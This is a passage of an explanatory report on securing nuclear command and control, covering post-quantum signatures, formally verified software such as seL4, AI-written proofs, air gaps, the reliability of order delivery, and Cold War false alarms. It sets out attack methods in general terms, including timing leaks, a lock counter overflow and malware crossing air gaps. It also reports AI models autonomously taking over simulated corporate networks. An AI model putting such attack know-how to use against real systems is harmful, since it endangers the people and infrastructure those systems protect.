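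A hybrid scheme reduces the risk by using an old method and a new one together. For signatures, a crew would accept an order only if both signatures were valid, so a forger would have to break both. Once either method fails, security depends entirely on the other. The NSA previously recommended against a popular hybrid that pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve but now allows it, and Valsorda takes the change as a sign of haste. If he is right about the curves, most of that hybrid's strength comes from ML-KEM. The review panel therefore wants NIST to standardize more methods based on different kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

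### Replacing an algorithm in old equipment

Nobody can promise that ML-DSA will last, so the NSA also wants equipment to have "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that the agency considers this as important as the strength of any one algorithm.

A phone can switch to a post-quantum algorithm through a software update. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). Equipment in a missile field or a submarine may have its algorithm built into a chip, and may lack the memory or processing power to run a new one. Its radio link may also be too slow for the longer signatures. At 50 bits a second, a 96-byte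 signature made with the P-384 curve takes about 15 seconds to send, while a signature made with the strongest version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum method, takes about 12 minutes.

Operators also have to replace a signature method before it fails. A device normally checks an update with the method it already has, so once an enemy can forge those signatures, the device can't distinguish a genuine replacement from a malicious one. After that, someone may have to take new hardware to every device.

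The sender and the receivers also have to change together. If headquarters switches to a new algorithm while a submarine is on patrol with the old one, the crew will reject a valid order. Letting crews accept both algorithms for a time avoids this, but a forger then only has to break the weaker one. The Department of War therefore counts a system as quantum-resistant only after it has stopped using the vulnerable methods. It also requires units to keep their ability to fight throughout the change, which in a nuclear system means continuing to meet the "always" requirement.

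Moving to post-quantum signatures is harder than moving to post-quantum key exchange. According to *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026), MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found that products with post-quantum key exchange are already shipping while signatures lag behind. Nuclear orders need the signatures more, because signatures protect against forgery, which is a greater danger than eavesdropping.

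The NSA's approved list is called the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, or CNSA 2.0. For general use it requires the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For signing software it also accepts schemes built only from one-way functions, which don't depend on lattices at all. The main American deadlines are:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms |
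| 31 December 2030 | All Department of War systems must support post-quantum cryptography or leave service |
| 31 December 2031 | All Department of War systems must use it |

Reports differ on the wider federal deadline. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to finish, but requires the most important systems to change key exchange by 2030 and signatures by 2031. Otto reports that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to change by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse said the new discovery should end any idea that this date was optional.

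The Department of War's own dates apply "unless otherwise noted", and it hasn't said publicly whether any nuclear system is exempt. It expects updating complicated weapon systems to be slow and expensive.

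## Can the computers that handle the codes be proved secure?

Replacing a weak algorithm does little good if an attacker can read the keys from the computer that stores them. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. OpenSSL didn't check the length of certain requests, so an attacker could ask for too much data and receive whatever was next in memory, including secret keys. The theft left no trace and didn't require breaking any cipher. Engineers can now prove that a program of about 10,000 lines contains no mistakes of this kind. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a whole nuclear command system, so its security also depends on keeping its computers separate and limiting their functions.

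### Ways around the cryptography

Fisher and colleagues describe how researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage took over an ordinary car's computers in 2011 without touching the car. One method was a song on a CD that played normally on a PC but triggered a programming error in the car's CD player. Another was a virus on a repair shop's diagnostic computer. Both worked because the car's internal networks were connected, so someone who got into the music system could also reach the brakes.

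Military equipment has the same kinds of weakness. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that testers had taken control of new weapon systems with fairly simple tools and gone largely unnoticed. Poor password management and unencrypted communications were partly to blame. The GAO didn't name the systems, but the team behind the report confirmed that the study included nuclear ones, according to Borja (2020) in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*.

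An attacker can also tamper with a part before the military buys it. Companies in several countries may design, make and assemble a single computer component, and a hidden function is almost impossible to find once it is built in. A 2018 inspector general's report, which Borja cites, found that three Air Force programmes had not followed some of the procedures meant to reduce this risk. The programmes included SBIRS, the satellite system that detects missile launches, and FAB-T, a family of terminals that carry nuclear orders by satellite.

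### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets a written specification. It can catch errors that testing misses. Suppose the lock on a weapon has to shut permanently after ten wrong codes. Its program counts every wrong code, even after the lock has shut, and refuses all codes while the count is ten or more. The program stores the count in eight bits, which can hold numbers only up to 255. After the count reaches 255, the next wrong code resets it to 0, and the lock accepts guesses again. A tester who enters a hundred wrong codes would not find this error.

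To prove that a shut lock stays shut, an engineer has to show that if the counter is at ten or more before a wrong code, it is still at ten or more afterwards. This is true for every number from 10 to 254 but fails at 255, so the engineer can't complete the proof and discovers the mistake. If the program stops counting at ten, the proof is easy because the counter stays at ten however many more wrong codes are entered.

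The proof covers only what the engineer has described. If a thief can reset the counter by disconnecting the battery, the proof is still valid and the thief gets ten more guesses. To rule this out, the engineer has to include power failures among the events the proof covers.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, the work of a research group in Australia. It is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls the computer's memory and decides which programs may communicate. Anyone who controls the kernel controls everything that runs on it. According to the seL4 project, the proofs cover four main properties, though not on every type of processor:

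- Functional correctness: the kernel's code, written in the programming language C, does exactly what the specification describes.
- Binary correctness: the machine instructions that the processor runs do the same as the C code.
- Integrity: a program can't change another program's data without permission.
- Confidentiality: a program can't learn another program's data without permission.

The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C. An early count by Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the proof, put the proof at about 200,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues put it at about 480,000 by 2017, or 48 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and the team spent another nine on research and better tools. In August 2026 the company Proofcraft (2026) completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, with support from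 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Since the researchers finished the first proof in 2009, nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification. In that time, the project has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. Most of the remaining risk is therefore in the proofs' assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out most of the assumptions below.

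| What the proofs assume | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The processor and memory work as described | A design flaw, tampering or a cosmic ray that changes a bit |
| About 340 lines of hand-written machine instructions are correct | An ordinary programming mistake |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | A mistake in code that runs before the proof applies |
| Devices that can write directly to memory behave properly | A faulty or malicious device overwrites the kernel |
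| Programs learn nothing from how long operations take | One program times its own work to infer what another is doing |
| The specification describes what users need | The kernel correctly does the wrong thing |

Timing leaks are easy to overlook because the program gives all the right answers. Suppose a program checks a 12-digit code from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, so an attacker who can measure the delay can find the digits one at a time, in at most 120 guesses instead of a trillion. The seL4 confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists preventing such leaks among its unfinished work.

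Hardware can also violate the assumptions in unexpected ways. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of flaws in how almost all modern processors carry out instructions. Borja notes that manufacturers issued many software patches, but none completely fixed the problem, and customers couldn't replace the chips because every chip on the market had the flaw.

A test of another verified program shows that the assumptions behind a proof are the place to look for errors. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine instructions, and its designer proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the code. The researcher John Regehr tested a range of compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, but they were in a part that the proof didn't yet cover and in CompCert's description of the hardware. He found none in the verified part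 after six years of computing time.

### Attacking a helicopter in flight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether verified software could protect real vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, hired professional hackers to attack a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The hackers had the source code and design documents, and six weeks for each attempt. They were not allowed to attack the hardware.

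| Version | Extra access for the attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | None | They took over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed or diverted the helicopter |
| Quadcopter after the first phase | None | They couldn't get in |
| Both aircraft after the second phase | Full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera | They destroyed the camera software but couldn't affect the flight |
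| Helicopter after the third phase | Malware from a disloyal maintenance worker or inside a new camera | They couldn't make it leave its permitted area |

In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its main mission computer. The attack damaged some subsystems, but the pilot didn't have to touch the controls.

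Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the design in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Engineers divided the mission computer's software into compartments and ran them on the seL4 kernel. One compartment held the cryptographic keys, and every command from the radio had to pass through it to reach the computer that flew the aircraft. The camera software ran in a separate compartment on Linux, an ordinary operating system that the designers expected attackers to break into. The two compartments could exchange messages, but the kernel gave the camera software no access to the memory that held the keys. The network software was also unverified. An attacker who seized it could alter or block commands, but the cryptographic compartment would reject any altered commands.

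The engineers therefore didn't have to verify everything. Most of them worked for Boeing and had no training in formal proof. The same arrangement would suit a computer in a missile launch centre, which could keep its codes in one compartment and its maintenance software in another.

The trials had limits. Klein and colleagues assumed that the cryptographic software was correct, excluded jamming, and had no single proof of the whole aircraft's security. A hostile state could also spend years on an attack and target the hardware. Even so, few security claims have survived a test in which the attackers started with the source code and a foothold inside the machine.

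DARPA's tools have since spread to other military projects. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* covers one of them. Fisher and colleagues list follow-up studies on ground robots, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites, but none on nuclear command.

### Proofs written by AI

The labor required has been the main obstacle to wider use. Leveson estimates that the most modern military aircraft contain 15 to 20 million lines of code. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 10,000 lines, proving 15 million lines correct would take 16,500 person-years. A 2006 study found fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide, so all of them working together would need more than three years to verify the code for one aircraft.

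AI models have changed these figures quickly. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that two leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4 that human experts had proved in three steps. Both models cited supporting results that didn't exist. By July 2026, *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) included an estimate that AI could prove everything in seL4's verification for $0.9 million to $1.8 million, based on a reported average of $12.60 per problem. That was not yet a large saving, since the original 11 person-years would come to $2.2 million if an expert costs $200,000 a year.

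In September, two researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. They spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions, plus the rent for some cloud computers. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the human contribution was 6,058 prompts. The agents worked for 2,153 hours, often several at a time. They were ordinary coding agents, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) presents evidence that such agents now do better than systems built specifically to write proofs.

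Larger projects followed within weeks. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) proved key security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal, down to its machine instructions. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

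People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow, but they do have to trust the specification. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that describe what the software should do and how the processor behaves. If one of those lines is wrong, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong property. Experts' time is now better spent reading specifications than writing proofs.

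The Signal result matters especially for old military systems. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues advised against trying to verify existing code, because it was much easier to write a program and its proof together. Chaudhuri and colleagues worked on Signal's existing code without changing it. A defence ministry could therefore try to verify software that it can't easily replace, if it still has a good description of the processor the software runs on.

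### Keeping computers apart

An air gap is a physical separation between a computer and outside networks. It works well against an attacker who has only an internet connection, but people still carry data across it. In 2008 a worm called agent.btz turned up on secret and top-secret Pentagon networks, probably because an authorized user had plugged in an infected USB drive. The Pentagon banned the drives for more than a year. The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010 and allegedly built by the United States and Israel, also reached isolated computers and disrupted uranium centrifuges in Iran. Malware can also send data out of an isolated computer by varying the noise of its cooling fans.

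Some connections are part of the design, because missile crews need orders and new targets, and commanders need data from warning satellites. A one-way gateway, or data diode, can limit the risk. In the simplest version, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software error can send data backwards along it.

A diode that carries data only into a secret network keeps secrets from leaking out through that link but lets malicious data in. Attackers can't get in through a diode that carries data only outwards, but malware already inside can use it to send secrets out. A launch centre has to receive orders and report the state of its missiles. It could use two diodes, one for each direction, but together they would make a two-way link, and the software at each end would again have to be trustworthy. With a single diode, the receiver can't request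 a damaged message again, so the sender has to repeat everything.

### Old equipment and simple equipment

Borja finds weak the argument, made by American generals, that their missiles are safe from hackers because the equipment is so old. In 2016 parts of the nuclear arsenal still used 8-inch floppy disks and computer technology more than 50 years old. Floppy disks do make an attack harder, because they hold little data and computers don't automatically run programs from them. But criminals distributed the first ransomware on floppy disks in 1989, and most malware is still small enough to fit on one. Military testers who examined decades-old systems also found updates to the original design that could let an attacker in.

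Leveson argues for simplicity, which old equipment often has but new equipment could have too. She wants NC3 designers to use hardware instead of software wherever hardware is easier to check, to give up some functions if necessary, and to exclude AI because nobody can assure its behaviour.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief signals, as engineers knew they would. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. In another case, a Navy pilot on a test flight aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as instructed. The aircraft's software was designed to choose a better-placed missile if something blocked the first. An antenna was blocking the dummy, so the software fired a live missile instead.

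Formal verification would not have prevented either accident, because both programs did what their designers had specified. A simpler design might have, since the Navy software could not have swapped missiles if that function had been left out. Leveson does praise the Space Shuttle's flight programs, which had very few errors. Their developers had carefully worked out what the software needed to do before they wrote it.

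The case for modernizing is that old equipment fails too. On 23 October 2010, all five launch centres that controlled a squadron of 50 missiles at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with them for almost an hour. One analysis traced the fault to a loose circuit card in one centre, which jammed the channel that all five shared. During the failure, the centres also couldn't send the signal that normally stops the missiles from accepting commands from an airborne command post, so the crews could not have blocked a forged airborne command.

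A similar fault had occurred in 1998, but the Air Force never made some of the recommended repairs. In 2011 it spent more than $10 million fixing the problem. Spare parts for such old machines are getting harder to find.

New equipment can also introduce faults. In tests of the FAB-T terminals in 2015, some nuclear emergency messages arrived corrupted or didn't arrive at all. Commercial parts cost less than custom ones but need frequent updates. The Air Force plans missile maintenance weeks or months ahead, so known flaws are likely to last longer in a missile system than in an office computer. Borja wants designers to deal with security before they build anything, when mistakes are cheapest to fix.

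Borja's evidence supports replacing old machines, and Leveson's supports doing so without adding functions. A new launch computer with a verified kernel and a short list of tasks would meet both concerns, but people will be tempted to use its extra computing power for other tasks.

### How much stronger attackers have become

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a much better defended network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on that network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes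 it as the institute's hardest test so far, with no deliberately planted way in.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, puts the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and $168, so a hundred such runs would cost about $17,000. The test was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the models' use for hacking.
- Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
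- One of the Windows security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked the latest security updates.
- A wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended.

The simulated network was also small and had no real users. Results are more mixed in tests against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39 percent success rate for that model on "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

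The models in AISI's test started with a connection to the network they attacked, so the result doesn't show that AI can cross an air gap. They could also use a data centre's computing power. Malware carried into an isolated missile system on a smuggled USB stick would have neither advantage and would have to rely mostly on what its makers had prepared.

AI is likely to help most with the preparation. An attacker could use it to search for flaws in a commercial component that the missile system shares with ordinary products, or to break into a supplier or a maintenance contractor whose computers are online. Many more states may become able to do work that once needed a large team of specialists.

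The pace of AI progress in hacking also matters for equipment that takes years to build. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they take human experts, and tracks the length of task that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have outpaced earlier projections. A security test shows only that a system withstood the attackers of its day, while a proof stays valid as attackers improve, although better attackers will find a false assumption sooner.

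### Yearly assessments

American officials were slow to test the nuclear system as a whole. In 2010 President Obama ordered a study of cyber vulnerabilities in the land-based missiles, and its conclusions are still classified. Three years later the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that nobody had yet fully inspected the rest of the arsenal. In 2017 the board called for yearly assessments against the most capable attackers.

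Section 499 of Title 10 of the US Code now requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess each year how well the nuclear command system could keep operating during a cyberattack by Russia, China or another adversary. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2022 also ordered an independent study, known as the fail-safe review, of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems.

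An assessment can cover the suppliers, maintenance crews and connections that a proof about a kernel leaves out. But finding no flaws means little unless the assessors had enough time and access, and the HACMS trials are a useful standard for both. At least one part of the nuclear system once fell far short of that standard. Documents released in 2016 showed that nobody had ever completed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, on the SBIRS warning satellites and their ground stations.

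## Can a valid order be guaranteed to get through?

Cryptography can't ensure that a valid order arrives, though it can make a crew reject a false one. An enemy that can jam the radio or destroy the transmitter doesn't need to steal a key or break into a computer to prevent retaliation. Cortino and Murphy write that deterrence rests on a "credible guarantee" that American forces can strike "under any circumstances". Nothing in the public record supports a promise that broad. The military sends each order by several routes and tests them regularly, which supports the weaker claim that an order will probably arrive if conditions resemble those of the tests.

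### How an order fails to arrive

An authentication tag is useful only if the message arrives. If a crew hears nothing, either the president has given no order or an enemy has blocked it. Headquarters can send authenticated test messages every few minutes, so that the crew can tell from silence that the link is down, but the crew still won't know whether it is missing an order. Asking headquarters may not help, because a submarine that transmits can give away its position, and an enemy able to block the order can probably block the question too.

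A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that the receiver is using. Military radios counter this, CSIS explains, by hopping between channels in a sequence that looks random to outsiders. The sequence depends on a shared secret, so cryptography does help with delivery here. If the radio has 1,000 channels, a jammer without the secret must spread its power across all of them. Only a thousandth of that power reaches the channel in use, though a jammer a thousand times stronger would still succeed.

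An enemy can also destroy relay stations or explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that drives damaging currents through wires and circuits. It also disturbs the layer of the atmosphere that some radio signals bounce off. Crews can cause failures too. Park mentions that some missile codes are physical objects, which people can lose. A crew with missing or outdated codes would have to reject a genuine order.

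Authentication can also make a crew reject a valid order that was damaged in transmission. Suppose noise flips one bit in 10,000. A 150-character message with a short authentication tag is 1,220 bits long, so the chance that it arrives intact is 0.9999^1,220, or about 88.5 percent. The crew must reject the 11.5 percent of messages that are damaged, even those that are still readable with a single wrong letter, because a forger's change might look the same. If headquarters sends three copies and the noise affects each independently, the chance that all three are damaged is about 1 in 660.

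Letting a crew re-enter an unlock code prevents most failures caused by typing errors. If a crew mistypes one digit in 1,000, it will get a twelve-digit code wrong about once in 84 attempts. A second try cuts the failure rate to about 1 in 7,000, while a thief's chance of guessing the code rises only from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. The second try won't help if the crew copied the code down wrongly.

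### Three links and one terminal

If three radio links each work with probability 0.9 and fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. An order sent over all of them therefore arrives with probability 0.999. But if all three feed into one terminal in the launch centre, and the terminal works with probability 0.99, that probability falls to 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989.

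| Number of links | Chance of arrival, links only | Chance of arrival through one shared terminal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.9899 |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.98999 |

Adding more links can't raise the last column above 0.99. A second terminal would increase the chance of arrival more than any number of extra links. With three links and two independent terminals, that chance is about 0.9989.

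Keeping links independent is harder in a war, because the enemy will look for whatever they have in common. The American system therefore mixes different kinds of link. CSIS lists copper and fibre-optic cables, and radio signals that travel in a straight line, along the ground, by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, or through aircraft and satellites. Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, quote General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. Using that many satellites is a good defence against missiles, but 400 satellites of the same design could all have the same software flaw or depend on the same few ground stations. An enemy who found such a weakness could exploit it without shooting down any satellites.

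### Fifty missiles at once

In 2010, a loose circuit card at Warren Air Force Base cut off five launch centres from all 50 of their missiles, which shows how a shared part can defeat a system with many backups. The centres normally take turns to query the missiles over buried cables, but one "didn't wait to take its turn", an Air Force spokesman said (quoted in Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

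*Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* (Burns, 2013) reports that the card was an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated. One recommendation that the Air Force never adopted after the 1998 fault was to lay a straightedge across the cards whenever someone replaced one. The 2010 investigators thought this check might have prevented the failure completely.

John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, told a panel that he had seen a single missile lose contact "maybe three or four times" in 300 day-long shifts, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Even if every missile had a 1 in 100 chance of losing contact on a given day, independent failures would cut off all fifty on the same day only once in 10¹⁰⁰ days. One card could cut off all fifty because they shared a channel.

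The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles (Associated Press, 2010), and officials cited the airborne launch centre as a backup. Borja supports this, since the missiles could still receive launch commands by radio. But the crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the fault and move all the missiles to one centre, longer than the likely warning time of an attack. During that time the squadron depended on the backup, and the crews could no longer block its commands.

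An officer at Warren, quoted by Wiese, claims that "there are no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". But one card disabled the squadron even though it had five launch centres, each able to control all 50 missiles. The Air Force's repairs in 2011 may have removed that weakness, but the failure shows that a list of backups can't prove the officer's claim.

### What Strategic Command measures

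The 2020 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses defines the reliability of "command and control procedures" as the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The measurement runs from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon, so it includes decoding, authentication and any permissive action link codes. The crew must also finish within a time limit. The measurement excludes the president's decision and the writing of the message, which happen before transmission.

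A missile flight test begins with an exercise emergency action message when feasible. Twice a year, the Air Force also takes crews through a launch on the ground, including turning the keys, and stops just before firing. The Giant Ball tests check the radio link between the airborne launch centre and the missile fields. Strategic Command grades this link on its record over 12 months, with 99 percent as green and anything below 96 percent as red.

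Each armed service chooses how to calculate the crew figure, subject to Strategic Command's approval, and the choice can change the result a lot. If crews pass all 200 tests over four years and then fail five out of 50 in the fifth, the cumulative average is still 98 percent, although the figure for the fifth year alone is 90 percent.

To be 95 percent confident that crews succeed at least 99 times in 100, the command would need about 300 tests without a failure. Flight tests alone would take decades to supply that many, so the services may add data from realistic training exercises if they document the source. Outsiders can't check whether the services have enough data, because no actual reliability figures are public and the public copy of U.S. Strategic Command's instruction, *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (2025), omits most of the text, which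 remains classified. The instruction shaped later practice, since Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) follows it.

Hayes's main criticism is that planners leave the crew figure out when they calculate the chance that a warhead will reach its target. If a missile works with probability 0.90 and its crew receives and acts on the order with probability 0.85, the combined probability is 0.765. (Both figures are his illustrations.)

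Planners need to know which failures the missiles share as well as how often failures occur. Suppose they assign two missiles to one target, and only one crew can launch them. The crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving the order, and each missile has a 0.9 chance of working if it does, so each missile has a 0.765 chance of success. Treating the missiles as independent gives a 0.945 chance that at least one succeeds. But if the crew misses the order, neither missile leaves, so the true chance is 0.85 × 0.99, or about 0.84.

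### What the tests can't reproduce

General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost connectivity with the nuclear force in 27 months, but that he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well. That record is encouraging, but it shows with 95 percent confidence only that peacetime outages happen less often than about once every nine months.

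Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, argued in 1987 that nobody could give a single meaningful probability that wartime messages would get through. According to Hayes's summary of his reasons, the chance changes from minute to minute as aircraft fly out of range, batteries fail and generators run out of fuel, though some links may come back later. An estimate would also have to account for whether each relay survives, how strong the jamming is and how nuclear explosions affect radio, all of which are highly uncertain. Around the same time, a study by Bruce Blair for Congress apparently found the communications system frighteningly vulnerable to a Soviet attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon*.

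Operators under attack would also improvise, but peacetime tests can't let them improvise freely without undermining the procedures that prevent unauthorized launches.

Hayes worries that precise figures will give commanders false confidence and make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. He is right that a 99 percent grade in peacetime tests doesn't predict performance in a war, but he gives no evidence that such figures have influenced a president. The tests are still useful for finding faults, because a link that often fails in peacetime is unlikely to work better under attack.

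### The dispute over eight zeroes

Another way to make a valid order more likely to work is to remove a check. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, says that the Strategic Air Command did this with the Minuteman missiles. Blair writes that the command installed coded locks but set them all to 00000000, because it worried more about a lock delaying a wartime order than about an unauthorized launch. When he was a launch officer in the early 1970s, his checklist told crews to make sure nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, had believed that the locks protected the missiles. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

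The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeroes "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, as reported in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair responded by citing the 1973 technical manual, which gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the dials. The launch checklist had no step for changing it. Blair also pointed out that the Air Force had shown Congress a picture of a newer panel, which crews received only in 1977.

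The denial could be literally true. According to the manual, turning a switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the equipment may have stored the real code while the dials rested at zero. But the evidence favours Blair on the point that matters most for safety, which is that the crew could have enabled the missiles either way. He quotes the Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which describes removing the enable code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". From then on, crews had to wait for the code to arrive in the launch order.

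When he explained the change in 2004, he stressed his own warnings about terrorists seizing a launch centre. The command's history gives a different motive. The command planned to save money by employing fewer crews, which included letting one officer sleep on duty, and it needed a technical safeguard to compensate.

*The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) objects that Blair confused permissive action links, which are inside the weapons, with "use controls" on the launch system. The Minuteman lock was a use control, so it could prevent a launch but couldn't stop someone from detonating a warhead removed from the missile. The correction doesn't weaken Blair's claim about the launch crews, and Bellovin agrees with Blair about the danger.

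Bellovin (2025) explains in *When your security is too secure* that permissive action links protected weapons in Europe from seizure, while coded switches on missiles at home were meant to restrain the launch officers. He adds that officers had reportedly found a way around the two-key rule, using a spoon and string to turn the distant key. He also attributes some of the resistance to locks to senior generals' distrust of President Kennedy.

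### How much checking is enough

Each added check stops some valid orders along with false ones, so someone has to decide how many checks to have. Suppose a new unlock code would cut unauthorized launches from ten every 100,000 years to one, but raise the failure rate of valid orders from 5 to 6 percent. If presidents gave a valid order once every 1,000 years, the code would prevent nine unauthorized launches for every extra valid order that failed. These figures are invented, but even with real ones, officials deciding whether to add the code would still have to judge how bad a failed order is compared with an unauthorized launch.

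They would also have to judge how an enemy would react, which tests of American equipment can't show. A general could argue that the code would make war more likely, because an enemy who expects orders to fail is more likely to attack. A critic could reply that no government would risk a nuclear war over one percentage point.

During the Cold War, military leaders usually gave priority to keeping the weapons ready. Blair (2014) endorses the journalist Eric Schlosser's finding that this priority overrode safety concerns, often without defense secretaries or presidents knowing how large the dangers were. If Blair is right about the Minuteman case, the officers who ran the missiles reversed a decision McNamara thought he had made.

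The same choice exists today. Borja notes that maintenance crews use extra pins or manual switches to prevent a missile from launching while they work on it. Using these all the time would make the missiles safer, but teams would need minutes to hours to reach the scattered silos and undo them. A government willing to wait until after an attack to launch, or to rely on its submarines, could accept the delay. The United States instead keeps its land-based missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles arrive.

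## Can cryptography show that a warning of attack is true?

A government that plans to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive has to be sure that an attack is really under way, and cryptography can't provide that certainty. A digital signature can show that a report came from a particular satellite and that nobody changed it on the way, but the satellite's software may have mistaken sunlight for a rocket. In three well-known false alarms of the Cold War, nobody had broken a code. Officers recognized the errors by checking other data and asking whether the alarm looked like a real attack.

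### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) retells a story in which an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when the aide called a third time and said that other warning systems had detected nothing. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so the story may confuse this alarm with one in June 1980 that did come at night.

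According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers cancelled the alert within minutes, after the raw satellite data and the radars showed no attack. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but officials had refused for lack of money. After the false alarm, the military spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

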